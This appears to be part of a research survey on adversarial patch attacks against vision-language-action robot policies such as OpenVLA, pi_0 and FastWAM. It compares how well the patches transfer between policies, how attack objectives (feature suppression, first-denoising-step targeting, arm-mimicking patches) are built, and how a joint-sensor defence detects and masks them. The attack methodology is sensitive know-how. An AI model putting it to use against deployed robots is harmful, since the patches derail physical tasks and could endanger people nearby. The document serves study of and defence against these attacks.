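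The fall from 92% to 86% on $\pi_0$ is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. But the best of the older patches brought $\pi_0$ down to 88.5%, and the 2.5-point gap between the two patches could easily be noise. The feature-space patch therefore has at most a small effect on $\pi_0$, and no clear advantage over the patches that target OpenVLA's tokens.

### A bound on the displacement that carries over

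Lu and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect transfer. They gave the same images to a surrogate and a target policy and fitted a linear regression from one set of visual features to the other. The regression explained about 65% of the variance in the target's features ($R^2 \approx 0.654$). They then assume that the victim's features $f_v$ are a linear function of the surrogate's features $f_s$ plus a remainder:

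$$f_v(x) = f_s(x)A + e(x)$$

Here $A$ is a fixed matrix. Suppose that the patch shifts the surrogate's features by $d$ and changes the remainder $e$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The victim's features then shift by $d_v = dA$ plus a change no longer than $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by $A$ can't shrink a vector to less than $\sigma_{\min}$ times its length, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the matrix's smallest singular value, so

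$$\lVert d_v \rVert \;\geq\; \sigma_{\min} \lVert d \rVert - \varepsilon$$

The formula for an inherited encoder, given in the discussion of pretrained backbones, is the special case where $A$ leaves every vector unchanged and $e$ is the change that fine-tuning made.

As an invented example, suppose the patch shifts the surrogate's features by 10 units, with $\sigma_{\min} = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 2$. The victim's features must then shift by at least 3 units. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is only 0.1, the right-hand side is −1, so the bound doesn't guarantee any shift.

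The second case may be closer to reality. Lu and colleagues conclude from their measurements that the two policies share a low-dimensional subspace, which means that the features correspond well along some directions and poorly along the rest. A matrix describing this relation shrinks the poorly matched directions to almost nothing, and $\sigma_{\min}$ reflects the worst of them. If the singular values are 0.9 and 0.02, a shift of 10 units becomes 9 units along the first direction and 0.2 along the second, but the bound guarantees only 0.2 for either, even before subtracting $\varepsilon$. Transfer depends on whether the patch's shift lies along the shared directions, so a patch could transfer very well even when the bound guarantees almost nothing.

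The $R^2$ leaves 35% of the variance unexplained, and it measures how features vary from image to image, which may differ from how a patch changes them. The bound also extends only to the projector, and later parts of the victim model may suppress or amplify the shift.

A better test would compare several victim models. If this explanation is right, a linear map from OpenVLA's features should predict the patch-induced shifts well in OpenVLA-OFT and poorly in $\pi_0$. Lu and colleagues report a single $R^2$ value, so we can't tell from it whether the relation is weaker where transfer fails.

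### How robust flow-matching policies are

The small effect on $\pi_0$ agrees with an earlier report that flow-matching policies are hard to disturb. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested policies under 17 disturbances, including camera noise, shifted images, reworded instructions and errors added to the motor commands. On average, $\pi_0$ outperformed OpenVLA by 27.9 percentage points. It outperformed $\pi_0$-FAST, which has the same pretrained vision-language model but outputs action tokens, by 5.1 points.

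The second comparison is more informative because OpenVLA differs from $\pi_0$ in its backbone and training data as well as its action head. It suggests that flow matching contributes only a small part of the 27.9-point advantage, although the gap between $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST widened as the noise increased. Guo and colleagues did not optimise these disturbances against the policies, so the results are weak evidence of resistance to adversarial patches.

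Tae and Lee's patch overcame this resistance by targeting the first of the ten denoising steps. At that step the network has only the random noise $z$ and the observation $o$ (the images, instruction and joint positions), and the noise contains no information about the right actions $A$. Since training taught the network to predict $A - z$, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is

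$$v(z, o) = \mathbb{E}[A \mid o] - z$$

which is the average action that the observation suggests, minus the noise. If the clean and patched runs start from the same noise, their first predictions differ by

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid o_{\text{patched}}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid o_{\text{clean}}]$$

For an ideally trained policy, attacking the first step therefore means shifting the policy's average action. By the later steps, the partly formed actions already indicate where the arm should go, so the images have less influence. Tae and Lee's measurements fit this account. Patches targeting any one of the first six steps broke nearly every task, while patches targeting one of the last four broke almost none.

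Targeting more steps made the attack weaker. A patch built against the first step alone eliminated 99.8% of $\pi_0$'s normal successes, compared with 77.5% for the first three steps and 79.7% for the first five. Tae and Lee attribute this to conflicting gradients, since a change to the patch that disturbs one step more may disturb another less. The gradients for the first and last steps had a cosine of about −0.35. At that angle, two gradients of equal length partly cancel, and their sum is 57% as long as it would be if they pointed the same way. When Tae and Lee removed the conflicting parts of the gradients, attacks on three and five steps succeeded every time, and an attack on all ten improved from 14.9% to 30.9%.

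Under attack, the robot behaved consistently across the five trials with plotted paths. The gripper closed within the first seven control steps, long before the arm was near an object, whereas it normally closed at around step 46. The arm kept moving, but its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 cm.

Tae and Lee probably go too far in attributing the failure of earlier attacks to their ignoring the denoising process. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked $\pi_{0.5}$ by changing each pixel of the camera image by at most 3 brightness levels out of 255. An attack on the final commands alone reduced the success rate by 98 percentage points, as did an attack that also targeted every denoising step. Random noise of the same size had no effect. With a limit of 1 brightness level, the attack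 that included every step reduced the success rate by 38 points, compared with 17 for the attack on the final commands alone.

Here, an attack that ignored the intermediate steps worked, and including all of them helped when the limit was tight. Pan and colleagues' attack was much less constrained than a patch, because they could alter the whole image and recomputed the change for each image the policy received. They also ran $\pi_{0.5}$ with five denoising steps instead of ten. These differences may explain why including more of the intermediate steps helped their attack but weakened Tae and Lee's.

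Tae and Lee's comparison also suggests that patches aimed at the final commands can work. They adapted UADA to flow matching and ran it three times on $\pi_{0.5}$. In the Spatial suite, it eliminated an average of 34.7% of normal successes, with a standard deviation of 46.2. Those figures are consistent with one run breaking every task and the other two breaking almost none. Flow matching may therefore make an effective patch harder to find without making the policy much safer once someone finds one. Targeting the first step makes the search more reliable.

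### Carrying a patch between $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$

A patch built on $\pi_{0.5}$ eliminated 99.3% of that policy's own normal successes, so both policies are easy to break with full access. Tae and Lee then tried each policy's patch on the other. The table gives the percentage of normal successes eliminated:

| Patch and width in pixels | Victim | Spatial | Goal | Object | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
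| Built on $\pi_0$, 32 | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 4.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −2.2 | 0.4 |
| Built on $\pi_0$, 64 | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 5.0 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| Random, 64 | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 4.3 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| Built on $\pi_{0.5}$, 64 | $\pi_0$ | 19.4 | 23.7 | 14.3 | 41.4 | 24.7 |

From $\pi_0$ to $\pi_{0.5}$, the larger patch did barely more harm than a random one on average and less in the Goal suite, so there is no good evidence of transfer that way. In the other direction, the average of 24.7% looks more substantial, but Tae and Lee did not test a random patch of that size on $\pi_0$. A random patch half as wide eliminated 3.7%, and a larger one would probably do more, so an unknown part of the 24.7% is due to transfer.

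Transfer depends on the victim's sensitivity as well as on the cosine between the two policies' gradients, so it can be asymmetric even though the cosine is the same in both directions. $\pi_{0.5}$ seems less sensitive than the other policy, since Tae and Lee needed a larger patch to break it even with full access.

They describe the weakness at the first step as shared by flow-matching policies, but the patch that exploits it as model-specific. Both policies react strongly to changes in the image at the first step, but different changes harm them most. This is a weak sense of "shared", because almost any undefended network fails against an attacker with full access. The result is better evidence that the method works on both policies than that they have a common flaw an attacker could exploit with one patch.

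The first-step calculation may explain why the patches are so specific. If disturbing the first prediction amounts to shifting the action the policy would otherwise take, Tae and Lee's objective is close to UADA's, and their patch can overfit to one policy's action head in the same way. They conclude that an effective attack needs gradient access to the deployed policy, but their experiment supports this only for patches built on a single policy with no attempt to make them transfer. Lu and colleagues' results within the OpenVLA family show how much a different objective can change the outcome.

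### What separates the two cases

The studies are easier to compare when all the results use the same measure, the share of normal successes lost:

| Surrogate and victim | Closest pretrained part in common | What the attack targets | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, then OpenVLA-OFT (all suites) | OpenVLA itself | Commands (UADA) | 58% |
| OpenVLA, then OpenVLA-OFT (all suites) | OpenVLA itself | Projector output | 94% |
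| OpenVLA, then $\pi_0$ | SigLIP | Commands (UADA) | 1% |
| OpenVLA, then $\pi_0$ | SigLIP | Projector output | 7% |
| $\pi_0$, then $\pi_{0.5}$ | PaliGemma | First denoising step | 9% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, then $\pi_0$ | PaliGemma | First denoising step | 25% |

Patch size doesn't explain the pattern. Tae and Lee's larger patch filled 8% of the wrist camera's image and transferred poorly, while Lu and colleagues' patch filled 5% of the image and transferred well to OpenVLA-OFT. A larger patch can strengthen transfer where it already occurs. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 79.75% to 20.75% as patches built on real-robot data grew from 3% to 10% of the image. Without random patches of each size for comparison, it is unclear how much of the drop came from covering the view.

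A camera mismatch can't explain the weak transfer between $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ either, because Tae and Lee put the patch in the same place in the same wrist-camera view. A mismatch may have contributed to the failed transfer from OpenVLA to $\pi_0$, since OpenVLA uses a single external camera, while $\pi_0$ also has a wrist camera whose image could stay clean. But a clean second view doesn't always protect a policy. $\pi_0$ still failed when Tae and Lee altered only the wrist view.

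The part of the policy under attack clearly matters within the OpenVLA family, where switching the target from commands to features raised the loss from 58% to 94%. Whether the same switch would help between $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ is less clear. Tae and Lee adapted an older attack that disrupts the vision encoder's output, building the patches with full access to each policy. The patches eliminated 25.3% of normal successes on $\pi_0$ but only 1.5% on $\pi_{0.5}$, where a random patch of the same size did more damage. A similar patch built on $\pi_0$ would probably work no better against $\pi_{0.5}$ than one built on $\pi_{0.5}$ itself, although Lu and colleagues' objective might shift the features further or in a more damaging way.

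The results best fit the explanation that patches transfer better between more closely related policies. Even the command-targeting patch took away more than half of OpenVLA-OFT's successes, far more than any patch did between the other pairs. OpenVLA-OFT starts from OpenVLA, which had already learned to control robots. $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ share a vision-language model, but each had its own large-scale robot training and has its own action expert. This separate training could have changed the inherited features in different ways, or taught the action experts to use them differently.

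*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* provides more direct evidence about whether robot policies inherit weaknesses from their backbones. It describes patches built using only the public vision-language models from which the policies descend, partly by disrupting the projector's output. These patches substantially lowered the success rates of some policies, and they worked best when built using the target policy's true ancestor. They had almost no effect on policies whose robot training had greatly changed the inherited representation, or on policies that generated actions by flow matching.

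Those two conditions are hard to separate because the study's only flow-matching victim, $\pi_{0.5}$, had also been trained extensively. The comparison between the OpenVLA and $\pi$ families has the same problem, since the close relatives use tokens or direct regression and the distant ones use flow matching.

Two experiments could help show whether the weak transfer to $\pi_{0.5}$ comes from the policies' separate training or from flow matching. Researchers could test a patch built on $\pi_0$ against $\pi_0$-FAST to measure the effect of changing the action head while keeping the same pretrained vision-language model. They could also fine-tune two copies of $\pi_0$ from the same robot-trained checkpoint, each on a different LIBERO suite, and test a patch built on one copy against the other. Separate training would be the more likely cause if this second patch transferred well, and flow matching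 if it didn't.

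## How policies locate their own arm in the image

Two policies can share a weakness without sharing any weights if their task requires them to solve the same problem. To move an arm to a bowl, a policy must locate both the bowl and the arm. Fu and colleagues argue that this need for visual self-localisation makes attacks transferable, because a patch mistaken for the robot's arm should mislead any policy that locates the arm before planning a movement.

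OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA have to find the arm by sight. *UniVLA* (2025) describes a policy whose only inputs on LIBERO are one external camera image and the instruction. The policy in *CronusVLA* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also takes three past frames, but no joint readings. OpenVLA doesn't take joint readings either, according to *VLANeXt Family* (2026). Adding joint readings may not help much, since *Think Proprioceptively* (2026) reports that supplying them only to the action head works no better than leaving them out.

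### Why patches come to look like robot parts

The idea arose when Wang, Han and colleagues happened to notice that some patches they had optimised only to disturb OpenVLA's commands looked like the joints of a robot arm. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, then built patches without using the model's commands, aiming instead to disturb the vision encoder's output and its match with the instruction. These patches also resembled robot arms, more clearly on OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT than on $\pi_0$.

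A simplified model shows why a false arm is so useful to an attacker. Let $h$ be the position of the hand, $g$ the target and $p$ the patch. Suppose that the policy moves the hand in proportion to the gap between the target and the place where it sees the hand, and that the patch pulls a share $w$ of this estimate towards itself. The estimate is then $\hat{h} = (1 - w)h + wp$, and the command is

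$$k(g - \hat{h}) = k(g - h) + k\,w\,(h - p)$$

The last term is the error. It does not contain $g$, so the patch causes the same error whatever the target is. If the hand is at 10 cm, the bowl at 30 cm and the patch at 50 cm, with $w = 0.5$, the policy estimates that its hand is at 30 cm, where the bowl is, and stops. The next image doesn't correct the error, because it contains the same false arm.

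Real policies don't have to explicitly estimate where their arm is in the image. But the arm is in view in nearly every training frame, while objects and instructions change between frames. A search for one adversarial patch that works across many frames could therefore easily produce an arm-like pattern.

Others attribute the resemblance to how the policies were trained. Wang, Han and colleagues suspect a bias from training on few kinds of robot and few camera angles. Xu and colleagues think that the encoder overfits to the arm's appearance, because robot datasets are small and external cameras show the arm in every image. They suggest that $\pi_0$ was more robust because its robot pretraining also included images from wrist cameras. When they had access to each policy's encoder, their patches raised the failure rate 53 percentage points above that of a random patch on OpenVLA, 50 on OpenVLA-OFT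 and 27 on $\pi_0$. The policies differ in many other ways, so the smaller effect on $\pi_0$ is only weak support for the camera explanation.

Lu and colleagues consider the resemblance a flaw in the attack. They think a patch that looks like a gripper has overfitted to the surrogate's robot and will transfer poorly, and they say their own patch avoids this mimicry. But when Wang, Xu and Li examined how several attacks affected the vision encoder, they found that this patch also produced robot-like features. The encoder can evidently represent a patch as an arm even when it doesn't look like one to a person.

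### How VLA-Hijack replaces the arm

Fu and colleagues designed the VLA-Hijack attack to produce this effect. One part of its objective suppresses the features of the original scene, and the other makes the patch resemble an arm.

For suppression, let $z_i$ be the encoder's output for region $i$ of the clean image and $\tilde{z}_i$ its output with the patch present. The attack minimises

$$\frac{\sum_i W_i \cos(\tilde{z}_i, z_i)}{\sum_i W_i}$$

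where the weight $W_i$ is larger for regions to which the encoder pays more attention. Fu and colleagues expect these to be mainly the regions that show the arm.

The injection part alternates between two targets for the patch's own features: the vectors for words that describe robot parts, and the average feature vector of the real arm, which the researchers obtain by outlining the arm in clean images.

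They built the patch on the OpenVLA version fine-tuned for the Spatial suite, then tested it on that version and 11 others. The table gives failure rates in per cent over 500 trials each. UADA is the most transferable of the eight older, action-targeting patches they tried, and the arm picture is a plain image of a robot arm used as a patch:

| Victim | No patch | Random noise | Arm picture | UADA | VLA-Hijack |
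|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial (surrogate) | 16.0 | 26.8 | 66.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 16.8 | 27.4 | 44.4 | 92.2 | 100.0 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 24.2 | 24.6 | 28.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| OpenVLA, Long | 45.2 | 48.6 | 60.8 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 88.2 |
| UniVLA, Object | 5.6 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 24.8 | 100.0 |
| UniVLA, Goal | 5.2 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 15.0 | 25.2 |
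| UniVLA, Long | 7.0 | 7.4 | 15.8 | 24.0 | 80.8 |
| CronusVLA, Spatial | 7.4 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 17.8 | 28.2 |
| CronusVLA, Object | 7.6 | 7.6 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| CronusVLA, Goal | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 25.8 |
| CronusVLA, Long | 13.8 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 18.0 | 17.8 |

Fu and colleagues report a headline failure rate of 61.64%, averaged over the 11 victim models other than the surrogate. Three of those are further versions of OpenVLA, on which UADA already caused 96% failure. Without those three, the average is 47.3%, compared with 15.5% for UADA and 8.2% for random noise.

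That average combines two very different results. UniVLA's failure rate averages 74%, compared with 7% under random noise, so the attack transfers strongly to a policy with a different action head. CronusVLA's failure rate averages 21%, compared with 10% under random noise. Nearly all of that increase comes from the Spatial and Goal versions, and the 3.6-point difference on the Long version could be due to chance.

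### How closely the three families are related

UniVLA and OpenVLA both start from the weights of Prismatic-7B, a vision-language model that already combines the components they share. The strong transfer to UniVLA could therefore come from these inherited weights as easily as from both policies needing to find the arm in the image.

Inheritance doesn't easily explain the weak transfer to CronusVLA, though. CronusVLA uses the same encoders and language model as OpenVLA, and its first training stage follows OpenVLA's recipe of predicting action tokens, while UniVLA's does not. By training history, CronusVLA is at least as closely related to OpenVLA as UniVLA is, yet the patch harms it far less.

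CronusVLA's design may offer some protection. Li and colleagues found that using past frames helped a real robot cope when the camera image repeatedly dropped out. But a patch that stays in view would appear in the past frames too, so they should help less here. CronusVLA can also look up what the robot did at similar moments in its demonstrations, which might pull disturbed commands back towards normal movements.

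Fu and colleagues also built patches on each of the four UniVLA versions. These caused average failure rates of 78% to 96% on OpenVLA but only 14% to 19% on CronusVLA. Fu and colleagues report no patch built on CronusVLA, so it is unclear whether the policy resists such patches in general or only those built on related policies. UniVLA's Goal version failed in only 63.8% of trials even when the patch was built on it, so its low failure rate in the table partly reflects that it is harder to attack.

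### Whether the ablations show cause

To test their explanation, Fu and colleagues removed parts of the attack and measured transfer from OpenVLA to UniVLA. The full attack produced a 74.25% failure rate. Without the suppression part, the failure rate fell almost to its level under no attack, and removing either injection target also weakened the attack noticeably. They conclude that the patch can't take the arm's place while the policy still detects the real arm.

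However, the suppression part acts on the whole image, not just the arm. Every region has a weight of at least 1, and the most attended region has a weight of 3. If the arm filled a tenth of the image, and every arm region had a weight of 3 and every other region a weight of 1, the arm would still account for only a quarter of the total weight. The weights also follow the encoder's attention, which in Fu and colleagues' example covers the target object as well as the arm. Wang, Xu and Li found that VLA-Hijack changes features across much of the image.

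The ablation therefore shows that disturbing the scene's features is necessary for this attack, much as Lu and colleagues found for theirs. It doesn't show that the arm's features matter more than the rest. Fu and colleagues already had outlines of the arm, so they could have compared suppressing the arm alone with suppressing an equally large area elsewhere. A similar control for the injection part would make the patch resemble another familiar object, such as a cup.

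The plain arm picture is also weak evidence that policies simply take anything arm-like for their own arm. If they did, the picture should have done more damage. Fu and colleagues point out that it did more harm than several optimised patches, but those were older patches that were built on real-robot footage and barely transferred. It beat only one of the eight patches built in simulation. Averaged over all 12 victim policies, it raised the failure rate by 7.4 points more than random noise did, and about four-fifths of that increase came from the four OpenVLA versions. Failures averaged 10.3% on UniVLA and 10.0% on CronusVLA, close to the rates with noise.

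### Comparing the image with the joint sensors

Since a patch can't alter the joint readings, a defence can use them to check where the policy locates the arm. Wang, Han and colleagues suggested in 2024 that physical constraints on the joints might expose false arms. Wang, Xu and Li later built a working defence on a related idea, after finding that attacks distort how the encoder represents the robot in two ways. UADA leaves most of the image's features nearly unchanged but adds robot-like features where the patch is. VLA-Hijack weakens the robot-like features where the real arm is.

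Their defence calculates where the wrist, palm and gripper should appear in the image, using the joint readings, the shapes of the parts and the camera's known position. It then estimates where the encoder places the robot. From clean training images, the researchers work out how features of the robot and of the background normally vary. For each region $k$, they compute how much better its features fit the robot than the background, and convert these scores into shares $\pi_k$ that add up to 1. If $d_k$ is the distance from region $k$ to the nearest region where the robot should be, the mismatch is

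$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, d_k^2}$$

For example, if 2% of the total share lies eight regions away from the arm and the rest lies on it, the mismatch is about 1.1. If a patch at that distance attracts 30% of the share, the mismatch rises to 4.4.

When the mismatch exceeds a threshold, the defence finds the regions outside the real arm that contribute most to it. It then hides them from the encoder's attention, a few at a time, until the mismatch falls below the threshold or the defence reaches a limit on how much it can hide. This doesn't require retraining the policy.

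Wang, Xu and Li measured detection by the chance that an attacked image scores higher than a clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the four suites, this was between 0.990 and 0.999 for seven kinds of patch on OpenVLA, and between 0.986 and 0.998 for three kinds on $\pi_0$. They set the threshold without using any attacks, by limiting false alarms on images with random-noise patches. At that threshold, the defence caught 97.8% of attacked images on OpenVLA, with false alarms on 1.7% of clean images, and 93.8% on $\pi_0$, with false alarms on 0.9%.

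They also tested an attack that adds a natural-looking second arm to the image without any optimisation. The best of five vision-only detectors scored 0.78 on OpenVLA and 0.71 on $\pi_0$, while the joint-sensor check scored 0.97 and 0.95. The joint-sensor check had a smaller advantage on the optimised patches, and one vision-only detector did slightly better than it on $\pi_0$.

Detection would be of limited use if the robot still failed. The table gives average success rates over the four suites, in per cent, without and with the defence:

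| Attack | OpenVLA, undefended | OpenVLA, defended | $\pi_0$, undefended | $\pi_0$, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.0 | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| UADA | 0.0 | 64.3 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Patch of Lu and colleagues | 0.0 | 63.0 | 76.3 | 91.5 |
| Patch of Xu and colleagues | 0.3 | 62.0 | 81.5 | 92.3 |
| VLA-Hijack | 2.0 | 62.3 | 21.3 | 89.3 |
| Added second arm | 4.0 | 60.3 | 45.3 | 83.0 |

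The researchers optimised the patches on each type of policy, using only the Spatial suite, so these results show transfer between tasks, not between policy families. Recovery is nearly complete in most rows, and the false alarms did no measurable harm on clean trials. Xu and colleagues' own defence, which retrains the vision encoder on attacked images, was less effective, and OpenVLA still failed in 66% of trials under their attack.

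On a real WidowX arm, OpenVLA had to pick up a yellow toy duck and put it in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. With the defence, the system detected the attack in all 20 trials and the robot completed the task in 16. The experiment tested only one task and one patch, and had no random-patch control, but the improvement from 5 to 16 is too large to be chance.

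The defence kept working when the researchers changed the lighting and background, with detection scores of at least 0.90, but it depends on an accurately calibrated camera. It also detects the mismatch caused by a 5-degree shift in viewpoint, with a score of about 0.95. This is useful for spotting a bumped camera, but it means that an alarm doesn't always indicate an attack. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that the defence can also miss attacks that change how the policy sees an object without affecting how it sees the robot. Patches placed under the target object, like those of Liu and colleagues, might be of this kind.

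### Attacks that leave the arm's features alone

If these patches work by distorting the robot's features, an attack that preserves those features should fail. Wang, Xu and Li tested this by adding a penalty to UADA for changing the encoder's output in the regions that show the real arm. As they increased the penalty, the patch's success fell to about that of random noise. The same happened when they penalised the mismatch $D$ itself, to imitate an attacker who knows about the defence. None of the patches both escaped detection and did much harm.

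This result is encouraging for the defence and comes closer to a causal test than anything in the VLA-Hijack paper. But the researchers tested only UADA, on OpenVLA's Spatial version. A heavy penalty also means the search puts less weight on disturbing the commands, so it could weaken an attack whatever features it protects. A control that protected an equal number of background regions would show whether protecting the arm in particular makes a difference.

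The result also does not fit well with their account of UADA. If that patch works by adding a false arm while leaving most other features nearly unchanged, then protecting the real arm's features should weaken it only slightly. Small changes to those features may matter a great deal, or the penalty may have weakened the attack in general. The penalty on $D$ is more relevant to the false-arm account, because it discourages robot-like features anywhere except on the real arm.

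The defence hides the regions around the patch, which should restore performance however the patch works, so we can't infer the mechanism from the recovered success rates either.

### A separate explanation or a shared feature

Self-localisation is best understood as a special case of shared features, in which the task explains which feature the policies share. Unlike the general account, it predicts that arm-like patterns should mislead policies even if their weights are unrelated. The feature also differs from the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues because people can recognise a robot arm too, but the policy mistakes a second arm for its own.

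The added second arm provides the best evidence for this view. It was made without using any surrogate's weights or gradients, yet it cut OpenVLA's success from 68% to 4% and roughly halved that of $\pi_0$, which has a different language model and receives joint readings. VLA-Hijack also damaged $\pi_0$ much more than the two attacks that disturb visual features more generally. The added arm has not been compared with another object of the same size in the same place, and a large unfamiliar object might confuse these policies just as much. That comparison is more important because Fu and colleagues' smaller picture of an arm had only a weak effect.

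The LIBERO recordings that all these policies learned from could also explain the result. To separate their effect from that of inherited weights, experimenters could train policies on different recordings of identical arms. They would also need to attack policies without the Prismatic parts, such as FastWAM. If an arm-like patch built on OpenVLA misled FastWAM much more than a patch of the same size resembling another object, inherited weights could not explain the difference.

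## Robot policies with different backbones

Liu and colleagues built an adversarial patch using FastWAM and tried it unchanged on OpenVLA-OFT and three other policies, with 400 trials per policy and condition. It harmed all four far more than a random patch did. FastWAM and OpenVLA-OFT share no known pretrained weights, so inherited weights can't explain why the attack transferred between them.

They made two versions of the patch. Both change FastWAM's last internal state before the command, but one maximises the size of the change and the other the change in direction. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the last column gives the drop beyond the random patch for each version, in percentage points:

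| Policy | Pretrained parts in common with FastWAM | Clean | Random patch | Size version | Direction version | Drop beyond random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | All | 95.5 | 62.25 | 35.25 | 32.5 | 27.0 and 29.75 |
| LaWAM | None known | 99.0 | 92.25 | 41.75 | 36.75 | 50.5 and 55.5 |
| Cosmos Policy | Possibly a related video tokenizer | 98.5 | 86.0 | 41.25 | 38.75 | 44.75 and 47.25 |
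| OpenVLA-OFT | None known | 96.25 | 87.5 | 49.25 | 50.0 | 38.25 and 37.5 |
| $\pi_0$ | None known | 93.0 | 76.25 | 24.25 | 26.0 | 52.0 and 50.25 |

Being related to the surrogate, FastWAM, does not predict how much a policy loses under attack. Cosmos Policy is the only victim with any likely relation to FastWAM, and its losses fall in the middle. Being a world action model doesn't predict the losses either, since $\pi_0$ is not one and lost about as much as LaWAM, which is. The way a policy generates actions fits the results somewhat better. LaWAM and $\pi_0$ use flow matching, as FastWAM does, and lost the most, while OpenVLA-OFT uses direct regression and lost the least. The gap between $\pi_0$ and OpenVLA-OFT is about three standard errors, but with only four victims the ordering could still have other causes.

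The Object suite gives the clearest evidence that the optimised pattern itself transfers, because a random patch there has almost no effect on three of the four victim models and lowers $\pi_0$'s success rate by 13 points. Cosmos Policy completed every trial with the random patch but only 7% to 8% with the optimised ones. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97% with the random patch and 35% to 36% with the optimised ones. In the Spatial suite, OpenVLA-OFT fell only from 88% to about 80%, which could be chance, so results vary a lot around the averages.

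The explanations differed most in their predictions for FastWAM and Cosmos Policy. Attacks should transfer strongly between these two policies if transfer comes from shared data, but only weakly if it comes from a shared backbone. The measured drop of 45 to 47 points favours shared data, and transfer evidently doesn't require a shared backbone. However, all five policies learned from LIBERO's demonstrations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of those demonstrations from that of more general visual features.

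### Patches reused across policies, and patches rebuilt for each

Other attacks that seem to work on many policies turn out to test something else. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*, a different group from the Lu and colleagues who attacked OpenVLA, reused one patch on several world action models, but those models have a public visual encoder in common. The researchers built the patch using only that encoder and six images from a single task, pushing the encoder's output as far as possible from its normal value. They then pasted it at a fixed position in the external camera's image, where it covered about 6.5% of the policy's visual input. They made one patch for LIBERO and another for RoboTwin, a benchmark of 50 simulated two-armed tasks. The success rates, in per cent, were:

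| Victim and benchmark | Clean | Random patch | TAPDreamer patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, LIBERO | 97.65 | 81.45 | 0.0 |
| DreamWAM, ignoring predicted frames, LIBERO | 97.5 | 84.55 | 1.45 |
| DreamWAM, using predicted frames, LIBERO | 97.7 | 86.1 | 1.0 |
| FastWAM, RoboTwin | 90.86 | 79.2 | 0.0 |
| Motus, RoboTwin | 86.62 | 82.4 | 10.6 |

The patch also worked on a real SO-101 arm that had to put a banana in a bowl. FastWAM's success rate fell from 92% to 0% over 50 trials, and DreamWAM's fell from 80% to 20% with the patch built for FastWAM.

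Measurements inside the encoder help explain why the patch works so widely. A random patch changed the encoder's output almost only at its own location, but with the optimised patch, 79% of the squared change lay elsewhere in the image because an attention layer had spread it. The change was also nearly the same in every scene. Its average over 12 images from the source task had a typical cosine similarity of 0.98 with the change in images from other tasks. Every policy that uses this encoder therefore receives about the same shift outside the patch, whatever the task.

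Lu, Jiang and colleagues found that restoring the clean values in the attention layer removed about two thirds of the change in both the encoder's output and FastWAM's commands. In Motus, restoring the branch that models how the scene changes undid 93% to 99% of the change in the commands, while restoring the branch that interprets images and language undid only 10% to 27%. This is strong evidence of an inherited weakness, but it is not evidence about whether attacks transfer between different backbones.

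The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) of Xu and colleagues is "model-agnostic" only in the sense that the method, rather than the patch, carries over to other models. For the main tests on OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_0$, the researchers built new patches for each policy, and separate patches for each camera where a policy had two. They transferred patches only from a base model to its fine-tuned version.

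Even that small step weakened the attack considerably. When the patch was built on the base model instead of the victim itself, the increase in failures over a random patch fell from 53 to about 28 points on OpenVLA, from 50 to 15 on OpenVLA-OFT and from 27 to 4 on $\pi_0$. Xu and colleagues did not test patches from one family of policies on another, so their results are evidence only about whether fine-tuned policies inherit their base model's weaknesses.

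### Which part of the surrogate to attack

Liu and colleagues also adapted four earlier attacks to FastWAM, giving them the same optimisation data, patch size and placement as their own. The remaining differences therefore come mostly from what each attack tries to disturb. Two of the four are TAPDreamer and UPA-RFAS, the feature-space attack that Lu and colleagues designed for OpenVLA. The others are DRIFT, which Tae and Lee aimed at the first denoising step, and PASA-KV, which disrupts the routes by which image information reaches the part of a world action model that generates actions. The table gives the drop in success beyond the random patch, in percentage points:

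| Attack, built on FastWAM | FastWAM | LaWAM | Cosmos Policy | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPDreamer (encoder output) | 20.75 | 3.75 | 4.0 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| PASA-KV (routes to the actions) | 26.25 | 16.25 | 9.75 | 6.25 | 3.5 |
| UPA-RFAS (visual features) | 13.5 | 11.25 | 11.5 | 21.25 | 27.25 |
| DRIFT (first denoising step) | 21.5 | 36.25 | 41.0 | 32.25 | 41.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, direction version (last state before the command) | 29.75 | 55.5 | 47.25 | 37.5 | 50.25 |

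TAPDreamer is very effective when the victim has the same encoder, but it hardly affected any policy with a different one. None of its four differences on those other policies is clearly larger than chance. One of them is Cosmos Policy, so the related tokenizers do not seem to share this weakness. The tokenizer is therefore unlikely to explain why Liu and colleagues' own patch transferred to Cosmos Policy.

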